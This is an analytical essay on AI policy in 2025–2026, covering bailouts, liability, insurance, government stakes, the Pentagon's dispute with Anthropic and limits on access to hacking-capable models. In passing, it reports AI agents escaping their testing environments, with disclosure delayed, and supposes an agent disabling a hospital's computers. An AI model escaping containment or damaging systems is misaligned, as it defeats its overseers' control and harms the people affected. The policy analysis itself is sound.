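David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said the next morning, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." Blaze Media also quotes his reason, that the United States had at least five major developers of frontier models and others would replace any that failed. Sacks added that he didn't think anyone had asked for a bailout. Sam Altman wrote the same day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail," he added in the post, which PC Gamer quotes.

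OpenAI had nevertheless asked for federal help nine days before Friar spoke, in a letter to the White House science office. The letter proposed extending a 35% tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centres, server makers and electrical equipment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that it also suggested grants, cost-sharing, loans and loan guarantees. OpenAI presented these as ways to expand American manufacturing, so they did not strictly contradict Altman's denial. But even without a guarantee, the tax credit would have moved part of the cost of data centres to taxpayers.

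In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that the government would have no choice but to step in. In January 2026, she asked Altman under what circumstances the company would seek or accept federal support. Warren inferred this strategy from OpenAI's debts and requests, but a company that only wanted cheaper finance would be expected to act the same way.

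A guarantee can encourage risky borrowing even if nobody intended it to. If an 80-billion-dollar loan has a 10% chance of default, and the lenders would recover half after a default, they expect to lose 4 billion dollars. They therefore charge for the risk and have reason to check whether the borrower can fill its data centres. A free federal guarantee moves that expected loss to taxpayers, so the borrower pays less interest and the lenders have little reason to check.

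### Debts and disasters

A debt guarantee pays a company's lenders when the company can't repay them. Disaster cover would instead pay victims, such as a hospital whose computers an AI agent has disabled. A company with guaranteed debts may borrow too much, while one with cheap disaster cover may test its AI too little. If a disaster bankrupted a company with guaranteed debts, taxpayers could pay the lenders in full while victims competed for whatever was left of its assets.

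People mixed the two in the November dispute, partly because of an earlier remark by Sam Altman. In an interview recorded on 17 October 2025 (*Conversations with Tyler*: "Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence"), he told the economist Tyler Cowen that once something gets big enough, the federal government is "kind of the insurer of the last resort". Altman explained in November that they had been discussing catastrophic risks, as with nuclear power, and that he did not want the government to write insurance policies for AI companies.

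Even without a policy, a government would probably help the victims of a huge disaster. That help alone would not make an AI company less careful, since it was never going to pay for losses beyond its means. The company would have less reason to be careful if public money replaced what it would have paid, or kept it in business for the benefit of its owners.

### Public and private support since then

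No federal guarantee of OpenAI's data-centre debt had become public by late November 2026, but in August Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI, had agreed to guarantee part of OpenAI's obligations under a 20-year lease in Ohio. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell 5% after early reports of a $250 billion guarantee. The final deal covered about half of the planned site and only defined portions of the lease and power payments. Lilly thinks investors' objections probably explain the change. Taxpayers would have no similarly quick way to object to a federal guarantee.

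Nvidia has its own reason to be generous, because OpenAI will fill the site with Nvidia's chips. Horowitz's opinion article *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* puts Nvidia's maximum exposure to guarantees at $118 billion. If several of Nvidia's customers failed together, the government might feel it had to rescue Nvidia.

Government support has also taken less direct forms. The Department of Energy is leasing federal land to the developer of the Ohio site, according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Who’s Going to Pay for the AI Boom?*. In November 2026, the Senate passed a permitting bill that Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, call a covert bailout. They object that the bill does not make data-centre developers pay in advance for new power lines and generators. Utilities would need only "reasonable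 financial assurances" of recovering the cost, and other electricity customers might have to pay if a developer went bankrupt. The bill promises no public money, so "bailout" is a strong word, but the bill would leave those customers with a risk they did not choose.

Lenders do not seem to expect the federal government to rescue every AI company. Horowitz cites a Reuters report that some bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, were yielding almost 18%. Investors who were sure of a federal rescue would accept a much lower yield. Lenders may still expect a rescue for a larger company such as OpenAI or Nvidia.

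### Proposals to shield companies from liability

Some lawmakers have proposed reducing AI developers' liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over mistakes made by professionals, such as doctors, who use their products. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical information about its model, and it would lose the protection if it acted recklessly.

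An Illinois bill from 2026, SB 3444, would shield a developer of frontier models from liability for harms such as 100 deaths or a billion dollars in damage if the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill. A court can easily check whether a company published a report, but would find it much harder to establish whether the company tested carefully. A company that expected to qualify for this protection would not reduce its liability costs by paying for the 2-billion-dollar programme.

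In November 2026, the White House's AI task force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report security flaws and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Reports differ on which companies would benefit. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes them as companies whose defences were overwhelmed by AI. That would include a victim such as Hugging Face. Shorouk News, an Arabic newspaper citing Bloomberg, says in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* that the aim was to make AI companies themselves report serious incidents. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer claim that the measure protects developers from damages, but Newsroom America and Geller describe only restraint by regulators, which would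 not stop a victim from suing.

Relief for victims could make them less careful about their own security, but it would not reduce what a developer owes them. Relief for developers is a harder choice. OpenAI and other companies often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. A promise of leniency might lead companies to disclose such incidents sooner, but a developer that can avoid a penalty by reporting an accident also has less reason to prevent it. A month earlier, the task force had taken the opposite approach, warning developers to report and fix incidents or face unspecified consequences.

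### Why insurers hesitate

Many businesses already have some insurance against AI accidents, because their ordinary policies don't mention AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most kinds of AI loss seen so far. But more insurers are excluding AI as losses mount. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. An exclusion may make policyholders more careful, since they now bear the losses, but the insurer no longer has a reason to inspect them.

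Insurers need to estimate how often losses will happen and how large they will be. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that AI systems are too opaque and unpredictable for insurers to do this accurately. It predicts that AI insurance will develop as insurance against cyberattacks did, from broad and expensive policies to specialised ones that reward particular precautions. That precedent is only partly encouraging, because cyber insurers have asked customers increasingly detailed questions but still struggled to learn which precautions work best.

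Insurers could not safely base premiums on expert opinion about AI disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the experts gave each of 18 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if companies and governments took no additional precautions. Saeri and colleagues caution that these averages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

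The experts considered users and the public most vulnerable to these risks, and developers and governments most responsible for addressing them. Saeri and colleagues call this mismatch a form of moral hazard. It is closer to an externality, since it would exist even if everyone could see how carefully developers worked.

### How the United States insures nuclear accidents

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Companies were reluctant to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and private insurers offered only $60 million of cover. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million from the government and capped total liability at $560 million. Later amendments replaced the government's share with a pool funded by reactor owners. In 2024, Congress extended the system for another 40 years.

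| Part of the loss | Who pays | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $500 million | The insurer of the reactor that had the accident | $500 million |
| Next $16 billion | The owners of all the roughly 95 reactors, in yearly instalments after the accident | Up to $166 million per reactor |
| Anything more | Congress decides after the accident | No fixed amount |

After a serious release of radiation, victims do not have to prove negligence. The cover that compensates them also pays for harm caused by designers and suppliers, so those companies have less financial reason to be careful.

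The pool gives owners a stake in one another's safety, because each may owe $166 million for every reactor it owns if another owner's reactor has an accident. But an owner owes the pool the same amount if the accident happens at its own plant, so the pool does little to encourage extra care there.

For the operator of a nuclear plant, losing the plant matters more than liability for harm to others. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, liability insurers paid about $71 million, while the clean-up cost about $1 billion. An AI company might lose much less of its own property in a disaster. Its data centres would probably survive, and it could retrain or replace the model.

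The nuclear industry responded to Three Mile Island by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants. The industry's mutual property insurer uses those grades in setting premiums. The liability pool's share of the credit is hard to determine, because owners also feared stricter regulation and public opposition, and government inspectors could shut plants down.

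The system gives nuclear plant owners no further reason to be careful about damage above the liability cap. They and their insurers would cover only about 16% of a $100 billion accident. Removing the cap would not enable them to pay the rest. Japan puts no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but the Fukushima accident in 2011 cost more than the Tokyo Electric Power Company could pay, and the government kept the company going with public funds.

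### Compulsory insurance, mutual insurance and strict liability

A government could require AI companies to insure against harm to others, as most countries require of drivers. As with the fire alarm, insurance would encourage care only if the insurer could check for it. Suppose an insurer covers $200 billion of the trillion-dollar disaster and charges $2 billion less if the company runs the safety programme, which is enough to pay for the programme. If the insurer can't tell whether the company runs it, there is no discount, and the company loses even the $1 billion incentive it had before it was insured.

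No insurer is likely to sell enough cover for a trillion-dollar disaster, because a loss that large would use up roughly the entire capital of American property and casualty insurers. Compulsory cover of $10 billion is more realistic. It would ensure compensation for victims of smaller accidents and pay for some inspection, but the premium discount for preventing the trillion-dollar disaster would be at most $100 million.

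*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders, through which frontier AI companies would insure one another against catastrophes. Suppose five companies each pledge 100 billion dollars to cover the mutual's claims. The 2-billion-dollar programme would then save each company only 1 billion dollars, but it would save the five together 5 billion. The mutual would therefore have reason to demand the programme and share its cost.

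To do that, the mutual would have to inspect its members, who are competitors with secrets to protect. The members might also agree on lenient standards that suit them all. Even a successful mutual would have only $500 billion to pay for a trillion-dollar disaster, and perhaps much less if the disaster lowered the value of every AI company at once. The nuclear pool can spread its costs over many more owners than an AI mutual could.

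*Underwriting the Agent Economy* also discusses catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The bonds would draw on much more capital than insurers have, and their price might reflect what investors know about the risk. But buyers, like insurers, would find it hard to judge how careful a company is.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if nobody can show that it was careless. Outsiders can sometimes identify carelessness after an accident. For example, several state attorneys general wrote in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026) that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its testing environment was isolated. When carelessness is harder to identify, strict liability gives a company reason to take precautions that a court would not have known to ask about. But it doesn't increase what the company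 can pay, so the 2-billion-dollar programme still saves it only 1 billion.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* favours strict, limited and exclusive liability for certain AI catastrophes, meaning that only the developer pays, and only up to a cap. A cap makes it easier for insurers to offer cover, but leaves developers with little financial reason to prevent losses above it.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay extra for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose the programme also cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 10% to 5%. With ordinary damages, the company expects to save another $0.5 billion, and the programme is still not worth buying. If courts triple the damages, the company expects to save $1.5 billion instead, bringing the total to $2.5 billion, and it buys the programme. The proposal works only if the disaster and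 the smaller accident share a cause, and if courts can estimate how much worse the accident might have been.

### When the victims are in another country

Foreign victims would find it even harder to get compensation. If they won a case in their own courts, they might still need an American or Chinese court to enforce the judgment where the company keeps its assets. If a government's own military system caused the harm, sovereign immunity would usually prevent them from suing that government. The Soviet Union paid no compensation to other countries for the fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Some countries have since joined treaties on compensation for nuclear accidents, but no comparable treaty covers AI.

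A government that ignores foreign losses can be in the same position as a company with limited liability. If 90% of the losses from the trillion-dollar disaster would fall abroad, the 2-billion-dollar programme would save people at home only 1 billion dollars, so a government that counted only domestic losses would have no reason to require it.

### Governments that share in the profits

Governments may also have a financial interest in the companies they oversee. By October 2026, the Trump administration had announced 43 deals involving shares in private companies or rights to acquire them, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The largest in the chip industry was an $8.9 billion stake in Intel, later worth about $41 billion.

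OpenAI has offered the government a stake in the company. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* describes talks about a 5% holding, in a fund to which Altman wanted rival companies to contribute equally. At OpenAI's November valuation, 5% would be worth $62.5 billion. When Time asked Trump about investing in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. An anonymous source had told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed a government stake.

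Thubron's *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* cites critics who warn of a conflict of interest if the government becomes both shareholder and regulator. If a safety delay reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, a 5% stake would lose about $6 billion. The conflict partly exists already, because the government collects less tax when a company's profits fall. But shares in one company would also give it a reason to favour that company over its rivals. Altman's proposed fund would reduce this problem by holding equal percentages of all the major developers, though the government would still profit from the industry's growth.

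Owning part of a company doesn't necessarily help the government see how carefully it works; the Intel stake, for example, came without a board seat. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger stake, 50% of the major AI companies, which would let the government block harmful decisions. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reports Sacks's objection that government control of AI could lead to mass surveillance and political censorship.

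Revenue from chip exports creates a more direct conflict of interest. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. The government would receive $2.5 billion for every $10 billion in sales while also judging whether exports threaten national security. Still, this is small compared with federal revenue of about $5 trillion a year, and officials also argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

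There is little evidence so far that these financial interests have changed how the government treats AI safety. Trump has mainly cited competition with China as his reason for rejecting a slowdown. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake*, OpenAI also delayed the wider release of a model in June 2026 at his administration's request, even though officials had already begun preliminary talks with AI executives about a government stake.

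Foreign governments can acquire stakes too. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, invested $3 billion in xAI in February 2026. Saudi Arabia therefore profits if xAI grows, but it has no authority to regulate how xAI tests its models in the United States.

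## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use

The US government also influences AI companies by deciding what to buy from them and on what terms. In March 2026, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, excluded Anthropic from its supply chain. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, even where those uses were lawful.

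### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

Anthropic had been a willing military supplier. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he believed deeply in using AI to defend democracies, and that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

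Anthropic's terms of use for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the military used the model.

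In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept the two exceptions. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

Amodei defended the two exceptions on different grounds. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. Better models could eventually resolve the first objection, but they would make the second more pressing. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found the terms unacceptable.

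The military's use of Claude abroad added to the tension. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an Anthropic executive had raised questions with a contractor about Claude's role in an operation that media reports identified as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but officials still began to ask whether they could depend on Claude during a mission.

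Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the new term. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation would imply that Claude is a danger, while using the Act would imply that it is essential.

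Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. The next morning, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the negotiations, emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach an agreement, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in California and Washington, one case for each law.

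In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures against Anthropic on 26 March. The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The court explained that it was weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two courts also reached opposite final decisions.

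| Question | Judge Lin, California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Which law applied? | A 2011 law on sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | A 2018 law on manipulation of a product by "any person" |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No, because nothing suggested that it would sabotage its model | Yes, because it trains Claude to refuse some uses, whatever its motive |
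| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld by two votes to one |

The two courts applied different legal tests, so both could be right about whether Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, but they can't both be right about why the Pentagon acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the D.C. Circuit majority, which pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it and that the Pentagon acted only when the talks failed. Judge Lin answered a similar argument by noting that the limits had also been in force for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and that the punishment came a day after Amodei publicly criticised the government's position.

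The timing can't settle this, because Amodei refused the terms and made his criticism in the same statement. Michael's memorandum justifying the designation is better evidence, and it supports both readings. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and rose further when the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The third judge in Washington, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented because she thought the law did not authorise the designation, and she did not address retaliation.

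On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to rehear the case, because it has overturned panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

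The court had not announced a decision by late November, so the designation was still in force. A settlement did not look close either. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's models were "definitely supply chain risks", according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### Whether rivals took over the work

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" in the deal "safety theater". He was describing a competitor on the day he lost the customer, so the memo is weak evidence of what OpenAI agreed to.

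Hegseth's January order suggests that OpenAI accepted the "any lawful use" term or something the Pentagon considered equivalent. A company can accept that term and still train its model to refuse some tasks. But the D.C. Circuit counted such training as manipulation in Anthropic's case, so OpenAI would be protected only as long as the Pentagon was content with how the company's models behaved.

The deal did not immediately end the military's use of Claude. According to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker, the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. By November, Michael said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". Anthropic also lost some civilian work when a partner that had been paying it millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

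Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. In April, news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's new model for finding weaknesses in software. Judge Lin found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Michael has called Mythos a separate matter of national security, and a department could reasonably use a supplier for defensive work without being willing to rely on it in combat.

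### The case for the Pentagon

Voters can't remove the head of an AI company as they can a government. If one supplier is allowed to rule out autonomous weapons, another is allowed to refuse to help defend an ally its owners dislike. People who favour Anthropic's limits would probably object to the second refusal, and the principle that elected officials decide on lawful military action applies to both. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports the administration, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a vendor becoming essential to a mission and then keeping control over lawful uses of its product.

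Dependence on such a vendor can itself be dangerous. Michael testified that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders suggested that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. The offer made the limits more flexible, but it would also have given a company a say during an operation, and a commander under missile attack can't wait for such a call.

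The government's lawyers also argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivery to reflect the company's own moral judgments. This would be hidden action, the textbook form of moral hazard, because the Pentagon cannot fully inspect the work of its agent, Anthropic. Anthropic has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before approving it. These tests could miss a well-hidden flaw, but the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. The same concern therefore applies to OpenAI, and agreeing to "all lawful uses" does not reduce it.

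Parts of the Pentagon's case are weaker. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from, and a supplier the buyer can replace has little veto power. The Pentagon could also have defended its authority by ending the contract. As Lawfare put it, "The government doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor." Michael also later described the limits as broader than the two exceptions. He told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development, but RedState, which was sympathetic to the Pentagon, lists it among the uses Anthropic permitted.

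Much of the argument also depends on what counts as "lawful." An elected legislature can decide how far the military may use AI for surveillance, but Amodei complained that existing laws predate the technology. Until Congress updates them, a term allowing all lawful uses leaves many of these choices to the officials who want to use the system.

### How the penalty changes suppliers' incentives

A company that insists on a limit normally risks losing one contract, but the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic put much more of its business at risk. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company to ask how the measures would affect them.

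Suppose a limit is worth $100 million to an AI company because some staff and customers would leave without it. Insisting on the limit means losing a contract that would bring $40 million in profit, so the company keeps the limit. If the buyer can also drive away other customers who bring $500 million in profit, the company gives up the limit once it thinks the chance of that penalty is above 12%. The limit might also spare outsiders $1 billion in expected harm, but the company doesn't count that in either case.

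A penalty can change suppliers' behaviour even if most of them expect to win in court. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), observes that the government had to win only one of its two cases to create risks for everyone involved. Suppliers may also respond more to the threat than to its legal effect. A cautious contractor might have dropped Claude after Hegseth announced a ban on all business with Anthropic, even though the Justice Department later told the California court that the designation at issue there would not stop contractors from using Claude on work unrelated to the Pentagon (*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*).

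The penalty also makes it riskier for suppliers to be honest about a model's faults. The Pentagon needs them to say when a model is not ready for a task, since they know most about how it fails. Amodei did so, and officials cited his public statements as a reason to distrust him. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in November, a think tank allied with Trump cited Anthropic's warnings about the dangers of frontier AI in a brief supporting the Pentagon. Another company might decide to keep such warnings to itself.

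Some evidence suggests that others in the industry noticed. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic in Washington. In California, 38 people who work on AI warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about its risks, and trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. These are predictions by people who wanted Anthropic to win, and they do not show that any supplier has dropped a limit on military use.

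Anthropic's experience may encourage others. It raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. Investors evidently thought the company could prosper without the Pentagon. A smaller company that sold mainly to the military could not count on the same confidence from investors.

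A single supplier's limit also provides uncertain protection. If the Pentagon can buy a similar model from another company that accepts its terms, a refusal may only change whose model it uses. The limit protects outsiders if all capable suppliers insist on it, if the refusing company has the only adequate model, or if the refusal persuades Congress to act. Anthropic made much the same argument three days before Hegseth's deadline, when it dropped its promise to pause alone.

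### Moral hazard or a dispute over authority

Anthropic and the Pentagon openly disagreed about who had the authority to limit military use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic stated its limits in the contract and the Pentagon rejected them in public, so neither side was exploiting the other's ignorance. Moral hazard would arise afterwards, when the Pentagon decided how carefully to use a model while other people bore part of the risk.

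Some mistakes would hurt the Pentagon itself. An autonomous weapon that attacks American troops or misses its target is of little use, so the military has good reason to test for those faults. It has less reason to worry about a weapon killing a foreign civilian by mistake, or a surveillance system wrongly collecting an American's data. Elections are a poor check on these two uses, which Anthropic wanted to exclude, because foreign civilians can't vote in American elections and the Americans affected are unlikely to learn about a classified programme.

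Anthropic's limits were not a strong check, since the company couldn't see whether the Pentagon respected them. They would mainly have given officials and soldiers grounds to object to an order. The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either prohibited purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, agreeing to the limits would have made little difference to it at first. But it would have given up the freedom to change its mind without asking a company. That freedom matters both to an official who cares about authority and to one who wants to take risks unobserved.

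The Pentagon's response to limits from other sources would help distinguish these motives. If it cares mainly about who has the authority to set limits, it should accept similar ones from Congress, or write them into its own binding rules and let inspectors check compliance. If it resisted those too, its objection to a private veto would look like a pretext for avoiding limits altogether. If authority is its main concern, it should also treat a supplier that quietly declines much as it treated Anthropic. If it treated that supplier more gently, this would support Judge Lin's view that officials were punishing criticism, a motive that is neither moral hazard nor a defence of elected government.

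Researchers could judge whether the penalty has spread moral hazard to other suppliers by looking at which limits those suppliers keep. If it has, they would be quicker to abandon limits that protect strangers than limits that protect themselves, such as a ban on using their models to build competing products. Suppliers that had simply accepted the military's authority would instead give up control over every kind of lawful use. Testing this would require the terms of OpenAI's agreement and others like it, before and after March 2026, and records of how the Pentagon tested the systems it bought.

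## The withholding of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from foreign users

While fighting the Pentagon's designation in court, Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos, its model for finding weaknesses in software, from most of the world starting in April 2026. The US government then took over part of deciding who had access, and in June it barred every foreigner from Anthropic's two newest models for 18 days.

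| Date in 2026 | Who limited access | What they withheld, and from whom |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Mythos Preview, from everyone except a small group of mainly American organisations |
| Spring | The White House | Mythos Preview, from about 70 more organisations that Anthropic wanted to add |
| 2 June | President Trump | The test for deciding which models the government should see first, from the public and other governments |
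| 12 June | The Commerce Department | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals |
| 26 June | OpenAI, at the government's request | GPT-5.6, from everyone except a small group of partners |
| August | The White House | Its finished rules for early access, from the public and from companies it had not invited |
| September | OpenAI | The full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, from everyone except a small group of testers |

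### Anthropic's limited release in April

Anthropic announced in April that Mythos could hack well enough to threaten cybersecurity around the world. The preview version had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic gave the preview to selected organisations rather than to the public, through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them.

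Most of this looks like caution. Anthropic gave up sales, said publicly what it feared and gave the model to people who could fix the flaws. A company trying to conceal a dangerous capability would have done none of these things. But caution may not have been the only motive. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that some observers saw the release as a publicity stunt, and Reuters (2026) wrote in June that the early fears about Mythos seemed overstated. By announcing what the model could do, Anthropic also told its competitors how far ahead it was, and in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model such news can make the participants in a close race less careful.

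The first group included few Europeans. The European Commission, the EU's executive, tried for weeks to get access and failed, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, warned there that selective distribution creates "a bottleneck for access to this power". Anthropic also declined to discuss the model's risks with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, it objected to the short notice. Fear of misuse can't explain that refusal, because discussing the model's risks wouldn't enable anyone to hack a bank. But one missed meeting is weak evidence of a worse motive, and Anthropic was holding talks with the Commission within weeks.

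### The White House and the queue for computing power

Anthropic soon wanted to add about 70 organisations to the 50 or so that already had Mythos. The White House rejected the plan, as the Wall Street Journal first reported and The Decoder summarised in *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Officials worried about security. They also thought Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors, and that new users might leave too little for the government, whose National Security Agency (NSA) was already using the model.

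The security worry is easy to defend. If each organisation had a 0.1% chance a year of letting an attacker use Mythos through its account, the chance of at least one such breach in a year would be about 5% with 50 organisations and about 11% with 120. Customers use the model over the internet and don't hold a copy, so Anthropic could cut off a misused account, but an attacker might do a lot of damage first.

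The worry about computing power is different because it concerns the government's priority access to it. Making a bank wait so that the NSA can keep its share does not make the bank safer. Even this motive was partly defensive, since the NSA protects American systems as well as spying on foreign ones, but the protection went to the United States.

The refusal did not last long. On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was widening access. Its plans came to include 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*.

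### The executive order of 2 June

On the same day, Trump signed an order that offered the government access to such models before anyone else outside the company.

The government already had some access to unreleased models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the three companies agreed in May to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had similar agreements and renegotiated them. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), some officials wanted the government to see every new model first, without the power to block it. An early draft of the order would have made government vetting mandatory. A later draft gave the government 90 days with each model, and Trump declined to sign it.

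The order he did sign, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary process:

1. The director of the NSA uses a classified test to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who will get it early.

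The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. It tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, but makes no such provision for foreign hospitals or banks.

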